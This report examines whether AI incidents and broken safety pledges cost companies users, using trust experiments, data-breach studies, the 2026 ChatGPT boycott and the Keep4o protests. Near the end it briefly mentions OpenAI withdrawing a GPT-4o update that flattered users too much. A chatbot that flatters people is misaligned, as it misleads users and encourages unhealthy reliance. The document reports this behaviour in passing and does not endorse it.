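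People who distrust one AI company can switch to another, so growth in the total number of users does not show that trust is irrelevant. Gemini gained trust in the United States, and in Britain the share of AI users who preferred it rose from 7.0% in March 2026 to 11.4% in July. But Google was advertising Gemini heavily at the time, and YouGov does not attribute the rise to any one cause.

To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after an incident at one company, ask separately about the product, its maker and new laws, and compare the answers with records of what they used. If people use the product because it is useful, those who lose trust in both the product and its maker will keep using it as before. If they judge the product separately from its maker, a broken pledge will lower only their opinion of the maker. If people express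 distrust through politics, those who lost the most trust will become the strongest supporters of regulation. Pew already surveys a standing panel of Americans, so it could ask the same people the same questions after the next major incident.

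## Experiments on broken promises and repaired trust

Surveys could not separate the effect of the Cambridge Analytica scandal from that of Facebook's other troubles that year, but an experiment can isolate a single cause. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and vary one detail of what the groups see, so any difference in trust larger than chance would produce comes from that detail.

### Taking money, with and without a lie

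Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) separated selfish behaviour from deception in *Promises and lies*. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a money game with an unseen partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. This was the same for all participants, and only the messages differed. Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a note falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some received a promise to return $9 from then on, some an apology, some both and some neither.

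The false promises increased trust at first but reduced it later. Judging from the partner's average earnings, about 67% of people who received the promises passed their money in the first two rounds, compared with 47% of the others. Among participants who received no further messages, the researchers estimate that 89% would eventually trust a partner who had been selfish but had not lied, but only 52% would trust one who had also lied.

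Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The long-run gap of 37 percentage points is extrapolated from a few rounds of good behaviour, and its margin of error runs from about 3 points to 70. The 36-point gap in the sixth round is more certain, and it shows that trust was still far lower after the partner had behaved well three times in a row.

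If a partner had not lied, a new promise raised the share of people who trusted that partner in the third round by 58 percentage points. After a lie, the same promise added only about 7 points. Apologies had no significant effect. By the sixth round, even the promise from an honest partner made little difference, because participants had seen how the partner behaved.

The partner's earnings also show when lying pays. Averaged across all the message groups, a lying partner earned $12.10 a round at first, against $8.53 for one that sent no false promises. Over the next four rounds, the lying partner earned $3.95 a round and the other earned $6.48. Lying gained about $7 at first and then cost about $10. A partner who expected the game to end soon would still have earned more by lying, as the promise-keeping inequality predicts.

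A laboratory that has an AI incident but had promised nothing is like the selfish partner who sent no note. If the comparison holds, it can regain trust by visibly behaving well. A laboratory that breaks a pledge would recover trust more slowly, and people would give its next pledge little weight.

But the partner in the game never meant to keep its promise, whereas a laboratory may have made its pledge sincerely and later broken it under pressure. The game also made trust easier to recover than it would be in a market. Participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, while a customer who has left a company rarely sees how well it treats those who stayed. The partner also took money from the person deciding whether to trust it, so the experiment did not test trust in companies that harm other people.

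### When to apologise and when to deny

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested whether the best response to an accusation depends on the kind of fault. They showed 200 students a filmed interview in which a recruiter tells an applicant for a senior tax job that people at her last firm accuse her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the rules, a fault of competence. Others heard that she had done it on purpose, a fault of integrity. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second study, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent.

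The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

| Accusation | What students knew | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Truth unknown | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Cheated on purpose | Truth unknown | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Did not know the rules | Found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Cheated on purpose | Found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |

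While the truth was unknown, an apology worked slightly better against an accusation of incompetence, and a denial worked much better against an accusation of cheating. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, because competent people sometimes fail. But most people assume that an honest person would not cheat even once, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later repentance.

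Once she was found guilty, students were much less willing to hire her if she had denied the accusation. On most other measures, however, lying about the cheating barely hurt her. Students rated her integrity at 2.72 after a false denial and 2.63 after an honest apology. Kim and colleagues warn that such small penalties give guilty people a reason to deny.

Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi apply the same distinction to organisations, classing performance failures as faults of competence and moral failures as faults of integrity. Most AI incidents would fall into the first group, where admitting the mistake and promising to fix it seems the better response. Companies in a crisis are usually advised to do this, as Fuoli et al. note, but the advice suits a broken pledge less well.

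A laboratory that openly replaces a strict policy with a weaker one cannot deny the change, but its managers can still dispute what kind of fault it was, for instance by saying they had misjudged which tests were useful. Kim and colleagues point out that the same incorrect tax return could be attributed to ignorance or dishonesty, and that the choice between these explanations largely decided whether people trusted the applicant again.

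The second study also suggests that people will deal with someone they consider dishonest. Among students who saw the candidate apologise and then read that she was guilty, those who believed she had cheated rated her integrity at 2.63, against 4.60 from those who believed she had not known the rules. Yet they were almost as willing to hire her, perhaps because they thought her more competent (5.78 against 4.30). The result is not firm, because in the first study the candidate who apologised for cheating was rated a full point less employable. Users face a similar choice when they distrust a laboratory but think its model is the best available.

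### The risk of making a pledge

A company that promises to behave well and then fails may end up worse off than one that never promised. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, tested this with three experiments on companies whose conduct contradicted their statements about social responsibility. People judged a company more hypocritical when its statement came before news of the bad conduct than when it came after. In both cases the contradiction made the company seem so much more hypocritical that the statement could backfire. Vaguer wording reduced the damage when the statement came first, and so did preparing people for possible bad news.

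The money game gives more direct evidence on whether to make a pledge at all than the order of events does. People trusted the partner less if it had made false promises, even though it behaved identically with and without them.

An AI laboratory that makes a pledge therefore takes a risk it could avoid by staying silent. Suppose a safety pledge would bring in business worth $50 million, and breaking it would cost the laboratory $200 million more than the same conduct without a pledge. Leaving aside the cost of the safety work, the pledge is worth making only if the laboratory thinks it has less than a 25% chance of breaking it. Laboratories that put the chance higher would stay silent, so customers could treat a pledge as evidence that the laboratory expects to keep it. But if a breach cost only $40 million, every laboratory would gain by making the pledge, including those certain to break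 it, and customers would learn nothing.

A heavy penalty for hypocrisy could also lead laboratories to make fewer and vaguer pledges without keeping them any better. People forgive vague statements more easily, so a cautious laboratory has reason to promise only "appropriate" testing, which gives outsiders less to check than named tests and a date would.

Researchers do not yet appear to have tested this with an AI company. In a simple experiment, they could tell two groups about the same release of an untested model, but tell only one group that the laboratory had promised to test it.

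### How one AI failure affects trust in others

An incident can also damage trust in companies that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people. The failures all concerned public services such as welfare benefits, not products from AI companies.

In one experiment, 205 people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care had fallen from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In the other experiments, the gap was usually between half a point and one point.

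Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told people that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others, the rating fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a human. If people simply disliked algorithms in general, the gap would have stayed open. In another experiment, giving a person the final decision lowered the rating from 5.39 to 4.30. The main experiments show that people expected more mistakes from a second algorithm than from a second person, but they cannot show how much trust people lost because they did not include a group that read about no failure.

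A further experiment with 299 people compared algorithms, people and brands. After one had failed, participants rated the chance that a second would also fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They mostly assumed that people had caused the brand's errors. If that assumption explains the lower rating for brands, a broken pledge may damage rivals less than an incident does, because skipping a promised test looks like a decision by particular managers, while a chatbot's dangerous medical advice looks like a failure of AI, which rivals also sell. But this is an inference from one experiment about benefit payments, and Volkswagen's deliberate cheating still hurt other German carmakers.

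If an incident at one laboratory makes people distrust all of them, that laboratory has less incentive to be careful. Suppose it has 100 customers and an incident makes 30 of them distrust its product. If they still trust its rivals, all 30 may switch. If they now distrust every chatbot equally, perhaps five stop using AI altogether and the other 25 stay.

A careful laboratory has reason to convince the public that its systems differ from its rivals', so that it does not share their blame. The experiment with different contractors suggests that people will take such differences into account, although its participants learned of them from the researchers, not from a company with a product to sell.

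### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

Everyone in these experiments learned about the failure, and most gave their answers within minutes. In ordinary life, many customers never hear about an incident, and others may have forgotten it by the time they renew a subscription. Some of the choices were also hypothetical. Kim and colleagues asked students whom they would hire, but none of them had to work with the applicant, and Longoni and colleagues asked people whether they would apply for benefits if they needed them.

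The money game involved real payments, but participants who refused to rely on the reformed partner lost only $3, keeping $6 instead of getting $9. The researchers also paid out for only one round, chosen at random. By comparison, a programmer who gives up the best coding model may lose hours of work every week.

In that game, people's stated trust also matched their behaviour closely. Only 24 of the 262 participants ever reported more trust in a round when they kept their money than in a round when they passed it on. But the decision to pass the money depended on little except trust, whereas the choice of a product also depends on its price, its quality and how much effort it takes to switch.

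Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, showed how easily small incentives can outweigh a stated preference for privacy. They gave 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 each in bitcoin and had them choose a digital wallet. The researchers asked some students for their friends' email addresses and offered others a free pizza in return. Students offered pizza were more willing to share the addresses, whatever they had said about privacy. The order in which the wallets were listed also affected how well students protected their own data. In Stanford News (2017), Athey said people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

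The students may have been consistent, because someone can value privacy and still value a pizza more. Survey questions about whether privacy matters don't measure that preference. The addresses also belonged to the students' friends, so much of the loss of privacy fell on other people.

Another finding was that reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance. An AI laboratory might likewise reassure users with a new safety statement without bringing back the tests it had dropped. In the money game, words did little to restore trust in a partner who had already lied, but those participants had lost money to the lie and remembered it, whereas most chatbot users will not have noticed that a safety test was missing.

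## What users did after scandals

Company records can show how many customers leave when leaving takes time or money, which it rarely does in an experiment. The best records come from businesses that lost their customers' data. For AI products, the main case is a boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026, for which there are daily figures on downloads, deletions and use.

### Customers after data breaches

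Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, used transaction records from a retailer that sold through several channels. They compared customers whose information hackers had taken with customers whose information was safe, before and after the announcement. The season and the economy should affect both groups alike, so any extra fall in spending among the victims is probably due to the breach.

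The victims spent significantly less, but many of them moved to channels the hackers had not reached, so the retailer kept part of their business. Its most regular customers cut their spending least. Customers who were not victims had also heard about the breach, and if some of them bought less too, comparing the victims with them understates the damage.

In 2015, hackers took the records of every user of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, which left no unaffected customers for comparison. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg instead compared members at the same stage of membership. For example, they matched men who had joined ten weeks before the breach was announced with men who had reached their tenth week before the announcement. The study covered 43,000 paying male users in the United States, according to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019).

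| Change in the share of users who did this, in percentage points | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted photos | +2.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Searched the site | −0.3 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Sent messages | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

By the third week, photo deletions had returned to normal after a single jump, but searches had not recovered at all and messages had recovered only slightly. *When the Data Are Out* describes "hints" that life was returning to normal, which fits the deletions but fits searches and messages poorly. Roughly 30% of users searched in a normal week, so a fall of 3.4 percentage points means about one searcher in ten had stopped. Three weeks is too short to show whether those men started searching again.

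Even so, the reaction was mild for such an embarrassing leak. Some men may have reasoned that leaving was pointless because the hackers already had their names. Married men reacted more strongly than single men, as one would expect if people respond to how much a leak could harm them.

Studies with longer records mostly find a recovery within months. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examined a breach at an Indian food delivery platform. Customers kept ordering, but digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash. The gap had closed three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had weaker effects. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) examined a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records. Its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

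*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no loss of business at Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The study compared debit card sales over 20 weeks at 188 stores that had a branch of the main competitor, Lowe's, within three miles and 114 stores that did not. Angry customers could easily switch only at the first group, so sales there should have fallen relative to the second, but the estimated difference was about zero.

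But the sales figures varied so much that a fall of 15% could have gone unnoticed. The number of visits is more informative, and it probably did not fall by more than about 5%. The test would also miss customers who stayed away from both groups of stores equally. Shoppers may also have thought their cards were no safer at Lowe's, because criminals had attacked Target with similar software less than a year earlier.

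Hydari and colleagues conclude that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may not work as intended, because legislators expected customers to punish careless firms. Their study covered one chain over 11 weeks, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the other studies had similar results, and they outweigh the earlier, only marginally significant finding that attacked companies' sales grew more slowly for three years.

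### Facebook and WhatsApp

After the Cambridge Analytica reports of March 2018, many people announced that they were leaving Facebook. In a Pew survey that May and June, 26% of Facebook's adult users in the United States said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. But Facebook reported 186 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2018, up from 184 million a year earlier. Its worldwide count rose from 1.40 billion to 1.52 billion over the same period.

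Both sets of figures can be right. People who delete the app can still use the website or reinstall the app later, and many who left for good may have been occasional users who rarely appeared in the daily count. Market researchers estimated that Facebook lost 15 million American users between 2017 and 2019, while the company reported growth, but that estimate includes people who left before the scandal.

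On 9 April 2018, Facebook began telling users whether Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) surveyed 380 American users just before that date and again about two weeks later, by which time 104 of them knew they were victims. On a seven-point scale, the victims' intention to keep using Facebook fell by 0.24 points relative to the other users, and their trust fell by 0.23. By November, neither difference was statistically significant among the 183 people who answered a third time.

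These effects are small, and the first may have come mainly from people who had taken the personality quiz themselves. Among victims whose friends had taken it, the intention to stay did not fall significantly. However, the design measures only the added effect of being a victim. The first survey came after three weeks of headlines, so the results do not capture any loss of trust shared by all 380 people before then.

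In January 2021, Facebook's WhatsApp told users that they had to accept new terms on sharing data with Facebook by 8 February or lose access. Many people believed that Facebook would read their private messages, although those remained encrypted and the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. Among rival apps, Telegram announced 25 million new users in 72 hours, and downloads of Signal rose sharply. WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May.

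WhatsApp reported two billion users in early 2020, and Mark Zuckerberg put the number above three billion in 2025. These figures are too infrequent to show whether the number dipped in 2021, but they rule out a lasting exodus. Telegram's 25 million new users were just over 1% of WhatsApp's total, and people could join Telegram without leaving WhatsApp.

### The ChatGPT boycott

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes", a phrase that could have covered domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government cancelled Anthropic's contract and moved to blacklist the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, the Pentagon had accepted limits from OpenAI similar to the ones Anthropic wanted.

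Many users still felt betrayed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had supported Anthropic's position before taking a contract worth up to $200 million, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. People posted instructions for deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The QuitGPT campaign had been urging people to leave ChatGPT since January, and some of its supporters objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group backing Donald Trump.

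*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the most widely quoted figures, which come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295% more often than on the day before, and downloads fell by 13%. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday, Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

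That day Altman wrote that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI amended the contract. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), Altman said that the company's agreements did not permit domestic mass surveillance and that any intelligence work would need a separate contract.

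### How many people left

A rise of 295% means that deletions nearly quadrupled, but Sensor Tower did not publish the number of deletions on Friday. The increase on Saturday would be 59,000 if 20,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, and 590,000 if 200,000 had. From Saturday to Tuesday, deletions averaged three times the daily level of the previous month. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and people who deleted it could still use the website.

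Sensor Tower's report gives 9% as the average change in deletions from one day to the next. IBTimes UK compared the 295% rise in deletions with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but that would mean 9% of users normally leave every day, and the app would lose 94% of its users in a month.

The fall in ChatGPT's downloads was also less dramatic than it looked, because they had risen by 14% on Friday. A 13% drop on Saturday brought them back to about Thursday's level, and they fell another 5% on Sunday. Claude's downloads doubled in two days, but ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users. If Claude's audience had doubled and every new user had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost one user in 60.

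Use of the product is a better measure than deletions or downloads. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and by 5% on Sunday. Part of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Website visits were 17% lower than in the previous week, but Lee gives the earlier date as 23 February, a Monday. If that was the day used, the weekend explains some of this drop too. Worldwide, daily use of the app rose by 3% on the Monday after the boycott began.

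The campaign's organisers claimed 1.5 million participants by 5 March, and another count was 2.5 million. OpenClawAI reports that the 1.5 million includes people who shared the campaign on social media or signed the pledge, as well as those who used its tool for deleting accounts. Even if all 2.5 million had left ChatGPT, they would have been less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

### What half a million subscribers are worth

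Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagined that OpenAI lost 10 million users to the boycott, far more than the organisers claimed. If 5% of them paid $20 a month, the company would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month in revenue, or $120 million a year.

The lost $120 million would be 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. (Alberto's figure of 0.33% is slightly too low.) If annual revenue rose steadily from $20 billion to $30 billion over a year, less than five days of growth would replace the loss. For the boycott to cause a loss of 5% of the target, more than six million subscribers would have had to leave for a full year, or about one in eight of the 50 million that Alberto estimates.

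The loss is larger relative to the contract that caused it. At $10 million a month, lost subscriptions would equal the contract's full $200 million in 20 months. By this measure, a boycott can make a single decision unprofitable while hardly affecting the company as a whole. But OpenAI probably also expected the contract to lead to more government work, so lost subscriptions would have to exceed the value of that work too.

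Lost revenue alone does not easily explain Altman's quick apology. OpenAI may have feared that the protest would grow, and it also had employees to reassure. Altman called an all-staff meeting for that Tuesday. The protest changed the contract's terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

### The following months

ChatGPT was losing market share long before the Pentagon agreement. Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* on 5 February that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, according to the data company Apptopia. Google's Gemini had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%, and xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. The boycott came later, so it did not cause the fall to 45.3%.

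ChatGPT's share can also fall without anyone leaving. If it has 69 of 100 users and keeps them all while its rivals grow from 31 users to 83, its share drops to 45%. One in five AI users had more than one of these apps, so a lot of people were adding a chatbot without replacing the old one.

ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott. In late July it was about to reach one billion weekly users (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). By early November it had 1.2 billion, 200 million more than two months earlier (ClawBeat, *OpenAI*, 2026). Growth was slower between February and July, at about 20 million users a month, and the boycott may be part of the reason. But OpenAI had planned to reach a billion by the end of 2025, so growth was already behind plan when the boycott began.

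Reports about ChatGPT's market position conflict because they measure different things. In June, Hale (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had lost its majority. Apptopia's figures had put it below half five months earlier. In September it still had more than 81% of sessions on six leading chatbots, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Someone who tries Gemini once and opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one user of each, but nearly all of that person's sessions are on ChatGPT.

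Claude also continued to grow. *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) listed it with Gemini among the apps gaining users in June. In November, Sina's ranking of AI apps by revenue, *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), put Claude's user count at 8% of ChatGPT's, up from less than 2% in March by Sensor Tower's ratio of 60 to one. The two companies may count users differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but Claude was clearly no longer a tiny rival.

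The boycott's share of this growth is much harder to determine. In early February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before those advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards, but Lee's figures imply that it was below 20th place on 22 February. If Lee is right, the effect of the advertising had largely worn off by then, and the Pentagon dispute accounts for most of the jump to first place.

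The timing of the jump also suggests that the dispute caused it, as does Gemini's much smaller gain. Gemini's American downloads rose by only 9% as the dispute broke, compared with a usual 2%. People who only wanted to leave ChatGPT could have chosen either app, so many of the newcomers seem either to have wanted to reward Anthropic or to have just learned that Claude existed. A recent Claude feature for importing a user's history from another chatbot had also made switching easier.

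Public data can't separate the boycott's effect from other causes after the first week or two. All the companies released new models, and Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots March 2026 Apptopia Data Brief*, noted that Claude had become better at keeping its users. The boycott probably led many people to try Claude, but whether they stayed depended more on how well it worked. Anthropic said free users had risen by over 60% since January, but that period includes the weeks before the dispute, so the figure cannot measure the boycott's effect.

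The boycott is weak evidence about the effect of safety incidents, because none preceded it. ChatGPT worked as it had the week before, but its users objected to a partner and a possible use. In the same week, Anthropic dropped a major safety pledge, and its Claude app still rose to first place. Most people who downloaded Claude probably either had not heard about the change or cared more about surveillance and weapons.

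The dispute is some evidence against the idea that customers ignore harm to outsiders. Few users had reason to expect an autonomous weapon to threaten them personally, yet some left within hours. But leaving was unusually easy. The boycott had one target, users had a free alternative of similar quality, and Anthropic's refusal let them reward one company while punishing another. Even so, too few users left to matter much to OpenAI's revenue.

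### Keep4o and the loss of a favourite model

Users have also protested when OpenAI took away a product they liked. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5. Users who missed GPT-4o's conversational style objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good after about two weeks' notice.

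For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Some people described a relationship with GPT-4o that had developed over months of conversation, and others argued that its replacement could not do what they needed. They also complained about changes made while GPT-4o was still available. From September 2025, for example, ChatGPT could switch to a different model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional.

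The total comes to about 250 posts a day, but one devoted user can write hundreds, so we can't tell from it how many people protested or how many of them cancelled. The first protest succeeded within days, but restoring an old model was a smaller concession than giving up a government contract. The second protest failed, even though OpenAI knew by then how strongly these users felt. The final retirement came two weeks before the Pentagon agreement, so some of the people who deleted ChatGPT at the end of February may have been angry about GPT-4o.

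### Which grievances move users

No study has compared these grievances directly, but the records suggest that people react most when they personally lose something or fear they will. Married men at Ashley Madison rushed to delete photos. Indian diners switched to cash, which protected them from the next theft. Most people in both groups remained customers.

*Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches*, an article in The Conversation, describes research in which fearful customers tended to stay away after a breach, while angry ones complained and returned. A third of the customers studied came back without changing their passwords. The ChatGPT boycott looks more like anger. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the first Saturday and passed 5,000 on the following Monday, while the number of app users barely changed from the week before.

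This fits the prediction, based on other industries, that an AI laboratory would lose users over leaked conversations but few over a skipped safety test. Users can still switch quickly to a rival over a dispute about values, but only if they hear about the dispute and switching is easy.

Pressure from users can also work against safety. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and the company later presented lower emotional reliance on the chatbot as one of GPT-5's improvements. The Keep4o users still wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it in August 2025.

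## Why users stay with companies they distrust

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's reputation fell sharply while its user count kept rising, so many people must have distrusted the company and stayed. Some may have stayed because their friends were on Facebook, or because they meant to leave but never did. Others may have heard only a mild version of the story, or seen no better company to move to. Researchers have measured most of these effects, mainly on social media and search engines, and some also apply to AI assistants.

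### Platforms that users wish did not exist

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly network effects keep people on TikTok and Instagram. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up the app for four weeks. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Students had reason to answer honestly, because exaggerating could lose them a payment they would have accepted.

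| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants at their university, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows compare the app with different alternatives, so they do not contradict each other. A student who leaves alone misses whatever everyone else is sharing, but there is much less to miss if the whole campus leaves. The average TikTok user was $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used the app. Being the only one without it would cost that student another $55, or $79 in all, so the student keeps using TikTok despite preferring that nobody on campus used it.

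Distrust can grow in such a market without affecting the number of users. Suppose a scandal makes TikTok worth $20 less to this student over the four weeks. Quitting while everyone else stays would still leave the student $35 worse off, so the student stays. The student would now pay $44 for everyone to leave, up from $24, but nobody offers that choice outside an experiment.

*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports why users stayed on a platform they wanted switched off for everyone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. For each social platform, more than half of students would have preferred a world without it, compared with only 5% for map apps, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the results.

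Not every user was caught in this trap. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a campus-wide shutdown, but only 46% of Instagram users would. About half of the people who started the surveys declined to join an experiment that might require them to give up the app, and they may have liked it more than those who joined.

Network effects also make rivals less attractive to anyone who leaves alone. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 900 young users in January 2025, days before the United States was due to ban TikTok. The survey asked how much they would need to be paid to give up another app. If they alone quit TikTok, about as many would value Snapchat less as would value it more. If the government banned TikTok for everyone, those who would value Snapchat more outnumbered those who would value it less by 15 percentage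 points. For Instagram, the same gap was 14 points if they quit alone and 48 points under a ban. When a scandal persuades people to leave one at a time, they therefore move to rivals their friends have not yet joined.

### Where Meta's users went during an outage

On 4 October 2021, a faulty command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet's dissertation, *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (2026), includes a study of the outage written with Dominik Rehse. The study uses data from software that recorded the device activity of about 14,000 people in the United States and Spain.

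For every ten minutes that Americans lost on Meta's services, they spent an average of only 0.7 minutes more on other social media and 0.6 minutes more on other messaging apps. The figures in Spain were 1.1 and 1.2 minutes. Total device use during the six-hour outage fell by 13% in the United States and 7% in Spain.

Nearly all the shift to other social media came from people who already used it. Americans who had used other social media in the previous four weeks spent about 0.8 minutes more on it for every ten minutes they lost on Meta's services. Americans who hadn't used it spent only 0.05 minutes more. Most users probably expected Meta's services to return soon, so they had little reason to set up a new account. But people who already have a rival's app would probably also be the first to leave after a scandal.

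The outage may also have had a lasting effect. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell by 2.6 percentage points more among its heaviest American users than among its lightest. In Spain, the difference was 2.9 points. The gap widened each week. Perhaps six hours without Meta showed people that they could manage with less of it. But Rehse and Valet identified the heaviest users from the four weeks before the outage, and some of them may have been using Meta unusually often that month and would have cut back anyway. Frances Haugen's accusations against the company, which came in the same week as the outage, could also have affected heavy and light users differently.

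### Defaults and inattention

A default is the product a user gets without choosing, such as the search engine preset in a web browser. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how much defaults matter in an experiment with 2,354 Americans who searched the web on desktop computers. At the start, 96% mainly used Google. The researchers randomly divided all the participants into groups and recorded their searches for the next two months.

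Researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. Most of them had little experience with Bing, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that they were using the product they wanted.

The researchers offered another group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Once they were free to choose again, a third of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19% of everyone offered the money, compared with 1.2% who switched when the researchers only asked. Two thirds of those who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they expected.

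The researchers offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for two days and gave no instructions after that. Of those who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of changing the search engine setting hardly matters. The larger obstacle is that about a third of users pay no attention to the choice and would not switch even if they strongly preferred the other search engine. If all users paid attention and judged both products correctly, Bing's share of this market would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have a large majority, so inertia explains only part of its lead.

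The experiment suggests why people may not leave a company they distrust, although it did not involve a scandal. Suppose a scandal makes 30% of a search engine's users want to leave. If a third of them never act on that preference, only 20% of all users leave. Users also learn nothing about the company's rivals from the scandal, so those who underestimate the rivals will stay with a company they now trust less.

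Many users might switch for a small incentive. A $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks. If distrust had made avoiding Google worth even $1 every two weeks to these users, they should have switched when the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, but hardly anyone who was asked did. Either they distrusted Google less than that, or they distrusted Microsoft about as much.

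Few users left even when the product got worse. For some users who had accepted $10 to try Bing, the researchers reversed the order of its search results. Those users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the true fall could have been as large as nine points. Still, people who tolerate bad results on every search seem unlikely to leave because a company skipped a safety test, which they would never notice.

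These findings come from desktop users who take online surveys. Changing a default may be harder on a phone, and people who never sign up for studies may pay even less attention to their settings.

### When an assistant discusses its own maker

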